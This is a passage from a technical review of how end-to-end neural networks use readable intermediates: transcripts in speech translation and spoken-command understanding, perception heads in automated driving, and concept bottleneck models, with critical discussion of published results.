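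where E is the average over training examples and noise, ε is random noise, σ is a noise level from the block's range and w(σ) is a weight for that level. Training adds noise to the correct answer and has the block recover it. The noisy answer comes from the training data, so a block can train without any of the others.

Training needs memory for only one block at a time. When the trained network runs, it starts from pure noise. Each block predicts the answer, and the network moves its estimate part of the way towards that prediction. For example, if the noise level should fall from 10 to 4, the estimate moves 60 per cent of the way.

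Shing and colleagues report that this method matches end-to-end training for several kinds of Transformer, including language models. Moon and colleagues object that the language model no longer learns by predicting token probabilities, and that its evaluation relied on scores given to generated text, some of them by another language model. The results therefore can't be compared with a gap measured in nats. NoProp, a similar method from 2025, used its own convolutional design and was tested only on classification.

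LoPT, from 2026, uses local losses after pretraining. The last block learns the new task, and the lower blocks learn to reconstruct the model's input vectors. This wouldn't work when training from scratch, because those vectors start out random and contain no information about language.

### Are the blocks modules?

Training blocks separately restores only part of the modularity of a pipeline, in which engineers can replace one module without touching the others. A designer can freeze a trained block and add new ones on top, as Belilovsky and colleagues did, but replacing a lower block usually breaks everything above it.

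The two-weight network with a side head shows why. The first block can meet the head's target of 1.5 with w = 1.5 and a head weight of b = 1, and the second block then learns a ≈ 2.67. A first block with w = 3 and b = 0.5 meets the local target equally well, but with the same second block it gives an output of 8 instead of 4. The local loss constrains only the head's output, while the second block takes h itself as input, and the scale of h is arbitrary. In a real network, h is a vector of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so its layout is arbitrary too.

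DiffusionBlocks is a partial exception, because each block receives a noisy version of the answer in a known format. In principle, an engineer could replace a block with another trained for the same noise levels. But the blocks pass along a rough version of the final answer, not an intermediate result such as a transcript.

To make a module replaceable, the designer has to give the next block the head's output as input instead of the hidden vector, which makes that output a bottleneck. In the two-weight network, both first blocks would then pass on 1.5, and either would work. In a speech system, any recognizer that produced Spanish text could feed the translating layers, but those layers wouldn't receive any information that the text leaves out.

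## Keeping a transcript inside speech translation and spoken-language understanding

Speech researchers have tried several ways to give the translating layers a transcript while still letting them use other information from the recording. These designs differ in how much the translation depends on the transcript. One way to compare them is to check whether each can still translate correctly when its transcript is wrong.

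*Searchable Hidden Intermediates for End-to-End Models of Decomposable Sequence Tasks* (Dalmia, Yan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a telephone call. The speaker says *pero tiene muchas cosas muy bonitas*, which a human translated as "but there are many beautiful things". The paper's networks transcribed *tiene* as *tienen*, which changes "it has" to "they have".

### Four ways to connect the transcript

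In a *pipeline*, which speech researchers usually call a cascade, the translation model receives only the text with *tienen*. The translation can still be right if the error doesn't affect the English or if the other words make the mistake obvious.

With a *shared encoder and separate decoders*, one network encodes the audio, one decoder generates the Spanish, and another generates the English. The transcript decoder is a side head, so either output can be right while the other is wrong.

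The translation decoder can also read the transcript decoder's states, the vectors from which that decoder picks each word. In a *two-stage model*, the translation decoder reads only these states. If the transcript decoder mixes audio into them, they may still indicate that *tiene* was almost as likely as *tienen*, so the translation can be right through leakage. In a *triangle model*, the translation decoder also reads the encoded audio. The transcript is then a pass-through intermediate, and the translation decoder can use the audio to bypass any mistake in the transcript.

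In a *transcript-first model*, a single decoder produces the Spanish transcript and then the English translation. If the transcript contains the error *tienen*, the decoder can still translate what the speaker actually said because it also has access to the audio.

Dalmia and colleagues ran a two-stage and a triangle model on this recording, and both wrote *tienen*. The two-stage model translated the sentence as "but they have a lot of nice things", and the triangle model as "but there are many very beautiful things". The example was chosen to illustrate such recoveries, so it shows that they happen but not how often.

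### Does a transcript improve the translation?

In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech*, Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 163 hours of Spanish telephone calls. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the words and short phrases that a translation shares with human ones. A pipeline scored 45.5, and a direct model trained without transcripts scored 47.3. Adding a transcript decoder that shared the direct model's encoder raised its score to 48.7. Since the translation decoder doesn't take the transcript as input, the extra 1.4 points must come from better training of the encoder.

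Their text translation model scored 57.9 when it received correct transcripts, so recognition errors cost the pipeline about 12 points.

Direct translation did worst in *Tied Multitask Learning for Neural Speech Translation* (Anastasopoulos and Chiang, 2018), which used three much smaller collections, two of them in endangered languages. Anastasopoulos and Chiang computed BLEU on characters, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Weiss and colleagues.

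| Wiring | Mboshi to French, 4.4 hours | Ainu to English, 2.5 hours | Spanish to English, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 21.4 | 16.4 | 24.2 |
| Direct, no transcript | 20.8 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Shared encoder, separate decoders | 21.0 | 18.3 | 26.0 |
| Two-stage | 24.3 | 19.8 | 26.8 |
| Triangle | 24.1 | 19.2 | 28.6 |

Letting the translation decoder read the transcript decoder's states improved every score over separate decoders. Also giving it access to the audio, as in the triangle model, helped only in Spanish. The triangle model's transcripts had 32 per cent of characters wrong in Mboshi and 59 per cent in Spanish, too many for anyone to use them to check a translation.

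For one Mboshi sentence, Anastasopoulos and Chiang show that the translation decoder gave more attention to the transcript decoder than to the audio. This is weak evidence that the translation decoder relied on the transcribed words, because the transcript decoder's states also contain information from the audio.

### Passing on the attention instead of the words

Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, found the same dependence on data size within one collection of Spanish calls. With 139,000 training sentences, the direct model scored 35.3 BLEU to the pipeline's 32.5, but with half as many it fell behind, 24.7 to 26.5.

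Recordings with translations are scarce, while transcribed speech and translated text are plentiful. When Sperber and colleagues kept all the transcripts and text translations but only 35,000 translated recordings, the direct model scored 23.4 and the pipeline 32.5. Extra transcripts and extra text translations each train only about half of the direct model. In a two-stage model, everything learned from that data remains part of the finished translator.

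But the two-stage model also reintroduces the pipeline's weakness. In this version, the transcript decoder computes its states from the encoder's last state and the characters already output, without new audio input at each step, so the states contain little more than the transcript, including its errors.

Their remedy, attention-passing, gives the translating layers only the attention sums, which are the weighted combinations of encoded audio that the transcript decoder uses to write each character. If the decoder writes *tienen* instead of *tiene*, it has probably still attended to the right stretch of the recording, so the translating layers get nearly the same input as if the transcript had been correct.

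To test how much each model depended on its transcript, Sperber and colleagues replaced it with the correct one or added random errors to 10 per cent of it. The table gives BLEU scores:

| Model | Correct transcript | Its own transcript | With added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 58.2 | 32.5 | 25.7 |
| Two-stage | 56.6 | 34.4 | 28.8 |
| Attention-passing | 40.7 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Attention-passing, with states added | 58.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 |

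A correct transcript improved the pipeline by almost 26 points and the attention-passing model by about 5. The attention-passing model's transcript therefore has little effect on its translation.

The best translator, in the last row, also passes on the transcript decoder's states. These states were blanked out half the time during training to discourage the translating layers from relying on them too much. The blanking didn't work very well, since the model responds to changes in the transcript almost as strongly as the pipeline does. But access to the states helped the model learn from limited translated speech, where plain attention-passing fell behind the two-stage model.

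### Do the transcript and translation agree?

Some translation apps show the speaker a transcript to check and show the listener the translation. Sperber, Setiawan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* that the two then need to match, even when they contain errors. In one of their examples, the transcript correctly has "replay", but the German translation has *ersetzen*, meaning "replace". An English speaker checking the transcript would have no reason to suspect a mistranslation.

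They trained seven systems on English talks. For German, 58 raters scored how well the transcripts matched the translations, without hearing the recordings, from 1 (completely different meanings) to 4 (little or no mismatch).

| System | Word error rate (%) | BLEU | Agreement rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 21.6 | 19.2 | 3.12 |
| Two independent networks | 21.6 | 11.0 | 2.20 |
| Shared encoder, separate decoders | 23.6 | 18.4 | 2.72 |
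| Shared encoder and decoder, run separately for each output | 23.6 | 19.0 | 2.78 |
| Two-stage | 22.2 | 20.1 | 3.17 |
| Triangle | 22.2 | 19.9 | 3.19 |
| Transcript first, then translation | 21.9 | 19.2 | 2.88 |

Human transcripts and translations were rated 3.59. The two-stage and triangle models came closest to that rating, slightly ahead of the pipeline. Writing the transcript first helped much less, even though the decoder had the whole transcript before it began translating. A newer speech model that writes a transcript before answering a question may likewise make little use of that transcript.

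Separate decoders sometimes produced a wrong transcript but a mostly correct translation. When one speaker said that really advanced civilization is based on advances in energy, the English transcript from the model with separate decoders contained "it dances in in energy". The model's German translation correctly said that such a civilization is based on energy, but omitted the advances.

Agreement between transcript and translation can also improve without any change in how the translation depends on the transcript. Sperber and colleagues had the triangle model produce several candidate transcript-translation pairs and kept the one whose words matched best. Measured agreement improved, but the word error rate rose from 22.2 to 22.6 per cent and BLEU fell from 19.9 to 19.5. To a reader, the selected transcripts would seem to account better for the translations, although the same network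 produced them.

### Searching for a better transcript

Like Anastasopoulos and Chiang, Dalmia and colleagues run a beam search over transcripts and keep the decoder states for each candidate. The translation layers then receive the best candidate's states. During the search, a separate language model or a CTC head can help score the candidates, as in joint decoding for speech recognition.

On the Spanish calls, the paper's own baseline with a shared encoder and separate decoders scored 49.5 BLEU. The searchable two-stage model scored 52.6, and 53.7 with the language model and CTC head. Adding attention to the audio, which makes it a triangle model, raised the scores to 54.1 without them and 55.0 with them.

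When 40 to 80 per cent of the words in a transcript were wrong, the two-stage model translated worse than the baseline, but attention to the audio made up much of the difference. When even more words were wrong, all three models did badly.

A searchable transcript also lets researchers repair one part of a trained network. When Dalmia and colleagues tested their two-stage model on people reading aloud, it mistranscribed 46.8 per cent of the words. Scoring the candidate transcripts with a language model suited to that material cut the error to 36.7 per cent and raised BLEU from 11.8 to 14.4, without retraining the translator.

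Word error rate doesn't reliably measure how useful a transcript is. On the development set, the language model raised BLEU by 0.5 points without changing the word error rate, while CTC scoring lowered the error rate by 0.5 points and raised BLEU by only 0.1.

### Understanding spoken commands

A voice assistant has to turn "set an alarm for 2 p.m." into an intent, setting an alarm, and an argument, the time. In *Towards end-to-end spoken language understanding*, Serdyuk, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this kind of task without producing any intermediate text, and reported reasonably good results.

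Haghani, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *From Audio to Semantics*, compared direct prediction from audio with three designs that use a transcript, all trained on 24 million commands. One design produced the transcript first, one had separate decoders, and one passed the predicted text to a second network. They found that intermediate text was crucial, especially for the arguments. This makes sense, because an argument such as "2 p.m." consists of words from the command. The best jointly trained system identified intents about as well as separately trained modules, and its word error rate on arguments was 18 per cent lower (relative).

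However, this experiment could not have revealed errors caused by ignoring tone, because Haghani and colleagues created the correct answers by applying grammar rules to human transcripts. Two commands with the same words therefore always had the same correct answer. Haghani and colleagues suggest that some intents, such as those that depend on background noise, are easier to predict from audio.

### When the words are not enough

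A transcript omits the speaker's voice, loudness and emphasis, just as it omits the rising pitch in *vienes mañana*. In *Direct speech-to-speech translation with a sequence-to-sequence model*, Jia, Weiss and colleagues (2019) kept some of this information by turning Spanish speech directly into English speech, optionally in the original speaker's voice. Their network translated slightly less well than a pipeline, but a pipeline could not have recovered the sound of the speaker's voice from a transcript alone.

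The accuracy lost to a strict bottleneck depends on how often information missing from the transcript changes the answer. Suppose a system has to detect sarcasm, and in a fifth of recordings the words are equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. A system that receives only the words will on average get half of those recordings wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent, however good its language model is. If the words are always enough to determine the answer, the bottleneck reduces accuracy only through the recognizer's mistakes.

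### The Cascade Equivalence study

Newer speech models connect an audio encoder to a large language model, so the language model can in principle use tone as well as words. In a single-author preprint, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asks whether these models do anything that a pipeline doesn't. Billa measures what the audio adds for a given task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

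where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the right answer and I the mutual information. The hypothesis is that when the transcript already contains everything relevant to the answer, a speech model will give the same answers as a pipeline built on the same language model, mistakes included. This doesn't strictly follow from the mathematics, because two systems can have the same information and use it differently, so it needs testing.

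Earlier comparisons of speech models and pipelines often used a different language model in each, so the two could disagree for reasons unrelated to the audio. Billa paired each of three speech models with a pipeline that used the Whisper recognizer and the speech model's own language model. For example, both Ultravox and its matched pipeline use Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no matched pipeline because its language model isn't available separately.

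The study measures agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of examples on which two systems give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On AG News, which has four news topics, c is about 0.25 if both systems use the topics equally often. A κ of 0.93 then means that they agree on about 95 per cent of the examples.

Ultravox reached this κ of 0.93 with its matched pipeline on AG News. Its κ was 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a film review is positive. On the commonsense questions, κ dropped to 0.65 when the pipeline used a different language model from Ultravox's. When Ultravox and its matched pipeline both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time.

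Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched pipeline, with a κ of 0.85 on news topics and 0.54 on film reviews. The words alone should be enough for both tasks, so this is evidence against the hypothesis as a general rule.

Even Ultravox's high agreement with its pipeline doesn't prove that it contains an internal transcript. On news topics, 81 per cent of the errors the two shared came from the language model, after a correct transcription. Two systems with the same language model may well make the same mistakes whenever they receive input with roughly the same meaning, whether or not that input is a transcript.

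The study tested emotion and sarcasm recognition on clips from television programmes. Ultravox's κ fell to 0.52 for emotion and 0.55 for sarcasm, and Qwen2-Audio's fell to 0.30 and 0.05. Yet the three open models seldom benefited from hearing the speaker. They identified 30 to 44 per cent of the emotions correctly, while the strongest pipeline, which had a different language model, identified 52 per cent. On sarcasm, Phi-4-Multimodal (61 per cent) and Gemini (68 per cent) both scored higher than that pipeline (60 per cent).

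### Looking for a transcript inside the model

Billa then looked for text inside two of the models by feeding their hidden states into the language model's output layer. In Ultravox's last examined layer, 34 per cent of the resulting tokens appeared in the correct transcript, while the highest figure in Qwen2-Audio was 23 per cent.

To test whether the text recovered from Ultravox was good enough to answer from, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's (κ = 0.94) slightly more than the Whisper pipeline's did. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic. On film reviews, κ was only 0.14, and the copy was right 51 per cent of the time, about chance, while Ultravox was right 84 per cent of the time. Ultravox must therefore have used information that this method didn't recover as text.

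Billa next used concept erasure, which removes the directions in the hidden values that predict a chosen property. Several properties were tested one at a time, each erased at nine layers simultaneously. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy in per cent, with the number of erased directions in brackets.

| What Billa erased | News topics | Film reviews | Commonsense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
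| Nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| First word of the transcript (159) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Characters in order (49) | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Character counts (48) | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
| Pitch and loudness (2) | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 | 53.2 |
| Random directions (159) | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |

Erasing the directions that predict the first word reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, and had the same effect on Qwen2-Audio. Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation of the speech.

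The collapse is too complete to support that conclusion. A model that had lost the words but could still answer would get about half of the film reviews right by guessing, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. Billa applied the erasure both while the models processed the audio and while they wrote their answers, and a language model needs text directions to write anything. Erasing only at the audio positions, or running the same erasure on typed questions, would help separate the two explanations.

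The random control is also only partly reassuring. Erasing random directions hardly affected results on news topics and film reviews, but it lowered Ultravox's score on commonsense questions by 12 points and cut its accuracy on emotion by more than half. Removing the same number of directions also doesn't ensure comparable damage. Erasing just two directions, for pitch and loudness, lowered Ultravox's score on commonsense questions more than erasing 159 random ones.

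Erasing those two directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only about 3 points on emotion and 4 on sarcasm, the tasks where they should have mattered most. Simple models trained on Ultravox's hidden values could still partly predict pitch in the last layer examined, so Billa argues that the information is present but largely unused. In Qwen2-Audio, the same erasure lowered accuracy on emotion by 18 points, which Billa takes as a sign that the model makes some use of the sound. But this evidence is weak, because random erasure lowered accuracy on the same task by 24 points.

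### Noise, and training a model to use tone

The systems differed more clearly when there was background noise. Billa added a babble of other voices, as loud as the speaker, to the tasks that depend only on words. The strongest pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on film reviews and commonsense questions. On film reviews, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the pipeline to 5.6 points behind.

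This result probably depends more on the recognizer than on the transcript. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, and a pipeline with a weaker recognizer might not have done as well. The recordings for these tasks also used synthetic voices, which vary less than human voices.

Billa suggests training speech models on pairs of recordings with the same words but different tones, such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading of one sentence, with a loss that pushes their hidden representations apart. The study doesn't test this, but the proposal addresses a gap in the training data. When a model can answer nearly every training example from the words alone, training does little to make it use the tone.

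## Keeping perception outputs inside an end-to-end driving system

In an automated car, the readable intermediate is a map of the surroundings that shows the lanes, the other road users and where they are likely to go. The final output is the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Many designs compute both in one network:

1. Cameras around the car each take an image.
2. An encoder turns the images into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a grid of vectors laid out like a map seen from above. A typical grid has 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide.
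3. Heads use the BEV features to predict where objects and lanes are and how each object will move.
4. A planner outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed times, such as every half second.

The main loss usually compares the waypoints with the path a human driver took in the same situation. The auxiliary losses compare the heads' outputs with labels for objects and lanes.

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the detection head draws a box in the right place. If the planner's only input is the heads' outputs, the pedestrian can affect the path only through them. If the planner instead takes only the BEV features as input, the detection head is a side head and its box is only displayed on the screen. A correct box then shows that the BEV features contain enough information to locate the pedestrian, but the planner may not have used that information even if the car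 brakes, since it may be braking for a red light.

### From the Neural Motion Planner to UniAD

An early system of this kind used laser scans and a detailed road map instead of cameras. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect objects, forecast their movements and assign a cost to every position the car could take. The system then sampled many physically possible paths and chose the one with the lowest cost.

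The chosen path depends directly on the planning costs, but the detections come from a separate head. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, Sadat, Casas and colleagues warned that a planner with this design might ignore the detections and drive unsafely. To prevent this, they made the network's forecast of which places will be occupied part of the planning cost, so a pedestrian forecast to be in a spot raises the cost of any path through it.

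*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) connected more tasks in a camera-based system called UniAD. Its modules pass each other queries, vectors that each gather information about one thing, such as a car or a lane. The tracking and mapping modules send their queries to a motion module, which forecasts where every road user, including the automated car, will go. The planner takes the automated car's query, adds a command such as "turn left", gathers more information from the BEV features and outputs a path.

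The planner therefore receives hidden vectors from the other modules, and never the boxes and lanes on the screen. A readable output affects the path only in a last step, which runs after training. An optimizer adjusts the planner's path, τ̂, to a new path, τ, that minimizes

λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_obs · Σ_t D(τ_t, Ô_t)

where Ô_t is the set of cells that another head expects to be occupied at time t. The first term keeps the new path close to the original. The penalty D falls off with distance from an occupied cell along a bell curve. If the curve's width, σ, is 1 metre, a cell adds 0.24 at a distance of 1 metre and 0.05 at 2 metres.

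Hu and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, to train versions of UniAD with different tasks. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and how often following the planned path would have caused a collision.

| Tasks in training | Distance from human path (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
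| All tasks, with separate heads | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Planning, tracking, mapping and motion | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| The same plus occupancy, all connected | 1.004 | 0.430 |

The full system had 44 per cent fewer collisions than the version trained only to plan. Training the same tasks with separate heads made planning worse than training with no extra tasks, which Hu and colleagues took as a reason to connect them. Adding occupancy prediction cut collisions sharply but hardly changed the distance between the planned and recorded paths. Some of the reduction in collisions may come from the optimizer, which moves the planned path away from areas predicted to be occupied, rather than from better features. In a separate test, the optimizer lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent.

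Hu and colleagues also describe a case in which the tracker missed some objects but the planned path was still reasonable. They present this as a strength, and it does benefit passengers. It also shows that the planner can respond to objects that never appear on the screen, probably because it can use the BEV features directly, bypassing the tracker.

### Switching the heads off

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rebuilt UniAD so that they could switch each task and connection on or off. They first corrected how earlier studies counted collisions. UniAD's method gave a collision rate of 0.38 per cent even for the paths that human drivers had actually taken, because it ignored which way the car was facing and used too coarse a grid. Correcting both faults lowered UniAD's measured rate from 0.20 to 0.08 per cent. The old method had also left out pedestrians, and counting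 them raised the rate to 0.40 per cent. UniAD's ablations therefore don't show whether the extra tasks help a car avoid pedestrians.

With the corrected method, removing the optimizer improved UniAD's collision rate from 0.40 to 0.16 per cent and its average distance from 0.83 to 0.74 metres. Weng and colleagues found that the optimizer often produced zigzag paths near several objects. The optimizer was the only step in which a readable output directly changed the path, and it seems to have done more harm than good, contrary to the original test.

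They then replaced the BEV features in the planner's input with either the output of a single module or the hidden vectors behind that output. This is close to a direct test of what the planner loses when its input is limited to human-readable outputs.

| Planner's input, besides the navigation command | Distance (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.66 | 5.88 |
| Boxes from the motion module | 1.10 | 0.97 |
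| Hidden vectors from the motion module | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Readable map | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Hidden vectors from the mapping module | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Readable occupancy grid | 3.26 | 1.85 |
| Hidden vectors from the occupancy module | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| BEV features and the motion module's vectors | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Hidden vectors worked far better than readable outputs in every case. However, a planner lacks lane positions if it gets only boxes, and car positions if it gets only a map. A fairer test of a readable bottleneck would give the planner all three outputs together.

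Oddly, vectors from the mapping module were almost enough to avoid other cars. Those vectors may contain information about traffic, which would be leakage. The test may also be too easy. AD-MLP, a planner with no cameras that uses only the car's motion and past path, had the same collision rate of 0.20 per cent, because most of the recordings show a car going straight. On 686 harder moments, mainly turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's rate was 0.94 per cent and UniAD's was 0.15 per cent.

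In another experiment, Weng and colleagues gave the planner only the BEV features and dropped one task at a time from training. With all the tasks, the collision rate was 0.20 per cent and the planned path left the road 0.32 per cent of the time. Without motion forecasting, these figures rose to 0.60 and 4.05 per cent, and without occupancy to 0.64 and 4.19. Dropping the mapping task didn't increase collisions, but the path strayed from the correct lane 3.03 per cent of the time instead of 1.20. Training on the tasks thus improved a planner that never received their outputs, much as extra outputs helped Caruana's road-following network use lane markings.

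Following these results, PARA-Drive trains all the tasks in parallel on shared BEV features, and its planner uses only those features and data about the car itself. After training, engineers can switch off the other heads, which makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, or run them less often for display and safety checks. Speed matters in a car, but benchmark papers often underreport computing requirements, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

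In PARA-Drive, switching off the perception heads after training doesn't change the planned path, so their outputs can't be part of the reason for a driving decision. Their losses affect the path only by shaping the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features during training.

This conflicts with Hu and colleagues, who found that separate heads harmed planning. The two systems use different planners and the two studies score them differently, so the conflict may come from these details. Both tests were also open-loop, so the car never follows the planned path and a small early error can't lead it into a worse position. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) makes the same objection to designs that loosen the connections between tasks.

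### Two scores with similar names

Many newer studies use NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores the result from 0 to 100. Its first version uses the PDM score, or PDMS:

PDMS = no collision × on the road × average(progress, time to collision, comfort)

The average is weighted. A plan that does well on progress and comfort but leaves the road gets zero for that scene.

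The second version uses the extended score, EPDMS. It also multiplies by scores for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. A plan isn't penalized for a fault that the human driver also committed. Because of these differences, PDMS and EPDMS values can't be compared directly.

*PRIX* (Wozniak, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the first score to test how much perception losses contribute. Its camera-only network has side heads that detect objects and label the road.

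| Auxiliary losses | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 70.4 |
| Object boxes | 82.3 |
| Road labels | 85.7 |
| Object boxes and road labels | 86.9 |
| The same plus object classes | 87.8 |

Wozniak and colleagues conclude that a planning loss alone is insufficient, and a gain of 17.4 points is large. But PRIX may depend on auxiliary losses more than other networks do. It doesn't use the cameras' geometry to build a bird's-eye view, so without the road labels, it has to learn the layout of its planning grid from the driven paths alone.

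*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect in TransFuser, another planner with side heads. Removing its detection and road-labelling losses lowered its EPDMS from 83.6 to 82.6. The tables give one score for each version and no estimate of the variation between training runs, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that the losses help.

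### Replacing readable targets with unreadable ones

That study was mainly a test of a different auxiliary loss, ViRA. During training, a large pretrained vision network with fixed weights processes the same images as the planner. The loss is lower when the planner's features are more similar to the pretrained network's. One part of the loss compares how different places in the scene relate to each other, and the other compares summaries of the whole scene. The method needs no extra labels for the driving data, and the finished planner runs without the large network.

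Zhang and colleagues tried five pretrained networks as targets for TransFuser, with and without the perception losses. The table gives EPDMS.

| Target for the planner's features | With perception losses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Untrained network | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| DVGT | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| VGGT | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| DA3 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| SAM3 | 89.0 | 86.4 |

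Using an untrained network as the target made planning worse, so the gain comes from what the pretrained networks had learned rather than from adding another loss. The scores for the five pretrained targets span 0.5 points with perception losses and 2.7 points without them. The perception losses helped with four of the targets and made little difference with DINOv3, so they work partly by reducing the harm from a poor choice of target.

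Removing the perception losses made TransFuser worse at staying on the road with every target, which the total score doesn't show. It scored 94.1 to 94.6 per cent for staying on the road with the losses, depending on the target, and 90.9 to 92.9 without them. With DINOv3, this figure fell from 94.4 to 90.9 even though the total rose slightly to 89.1. That total is a little suspicious. Leaving the road makes a scene's score zero, so the total can't exceed 90.9, which leaves very little room for all other faults.

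Zhang and colleagues then trained a different planner, ViRA-Diffusion, with DINOv3 as the target and no perception losses, and it scored 92.3. The same kind of planner scored 91.3 to 91.9 with perception losses, depending on the target, so removing the losses doesn't seem to have lowered the score on this benchmark.

The claim that ViRA-Diffusion beats the best rival by 1.9 points is less secure. ViRA-Diffusion scored 98.2 for progress, while the six rivals in that comparison scored between 86.6 and 91.1, and several of them were better at staying on the road. The EPDMS for human drivers also differs between the two papers, from 97.9 in the ViRA paper to 90.3 in the PRIX paper, again mostly because of progress. TransFuser scored 83.6 in one paper and 76.7 in the other. The papers evidently calculated the score in different ways, and a similar difference may explain part of ViRA-Diffusion's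 lead. The comparisons between the versions of TransFuser in the table don't have this problem, because every version scored about 98 for progress in that test.

ViRA-Diffusion also trains its planner with an auxiliary loss on a hidden layer, not only a loss on the final output. The target for that layer is another network's features, which people can't read. The result suggests that a planner may not need *human-readable* targets, but it is weaker evidence about whether a planner needs intermediate targets at all.

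High NAVSIM scores may not carry over to longer drives. Zhang and colleagues also used HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator in which the car follows the planned path and other vehicles react. The HUGSIM score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of safety and comfort. TransFuser and a similar planner, both trained with ViRA and perception losses, scored only 24.8 and 28.6 out of 100. The test was hard because they had no HUGSIM data in training, but the results show that a planner can score near 90 on NAVSIM and still do poorly in closed-loop simulation.

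### Deciding whether to keep the heads

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the usual argument for readable modules, that engineers can trace an error to its source. Side heads allow a weaker form of this tracing. If the car nearly hits a cyclist who was missing from the screen, the BEV features may not have contained the cyclist. If the cyclist was on the screen, engineers should look at the planner first. Zhang and colleagues show cases like the second, where the displayed map became more complete but the path was still poor.

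The heads can also support a safety check that rejects any path through a detected object, even if the planner ignored that object. But the planner and the heads use the same BEV features, so both will probably miss an object that is missing from those features. The check also fails when the heads are inaccurate. In TransFuser's predicted map, the pedestrian areas overlapped with the true ones by less than 0.5 per cent of their combined area, whichever target ViRA used. A check based on that map would miss almost every pedestrian, although TransFuser also has a separate detection head.

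Perception labels may also reduce how much driving data a planner needs. In PRIX, a recorded path provides 24 numbers per scene, for the car's position and direction at eight moments, while a labelled road map provides a target for every cell. This could plausibly explain the large gain in PRIX, but the experiment used a fixed amount of data, so it didn't test this explanation.

However, people have to produce or check the labels, which is expensive at the scale of a commercial fleet. Kapse notes that a box and a class name omit the surrounding scene, which could matter to a decision. They also don't record details such as a pedestrian looking at a phone. The planner can still use such information when perception is a side head, but not when it is a bottleneck.

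Developers have not settled on one design. In 2023, Hu and colleagues wrote that most companies used a separate model for each task, and listed products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as examples of networks with several heads on shared features. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes hybrid designs as a response to worries about interpretability and safety, but uses a fully end-to-end network in its own experiments.

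A team that no longer needs perception losses for accuracy can still produce perception outputs for a display. It can train perception heads on the already trained BEV features, with a stop-gradient between the features and the heads. The team then needs only enough labels to train the heads. Because the heads' losses don't alter the features, it can also add or retrain a head without changing how the car drives.

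## Routing the whole decision through supervised concepts

In PARA-Drive, engineers can switch off every perception head without changing the planned path. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, an encoder turns the input into a short list of labelled concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and a second network predicts the answer from that list alone.

Earlier models of this kind lost out to end-to-end networks, which were more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that a modern version could compete. If g is the encoder and f the second network, the model computes

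ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

An ordinary network can be made to route its decision through concepts by resizing one hidden layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that compares each unit with its label. Training needs concept labels, but the finished model works from the input alone.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use for the grade. In the other, it identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The attribute labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings".

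### Three ways to train it

In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the second network learns to predict the answer from those same labels. The two networks are connected only after training, as in a pipeline. In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the second network then learns from the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes. In both cases, no gradient from the answer reaches the encoder.

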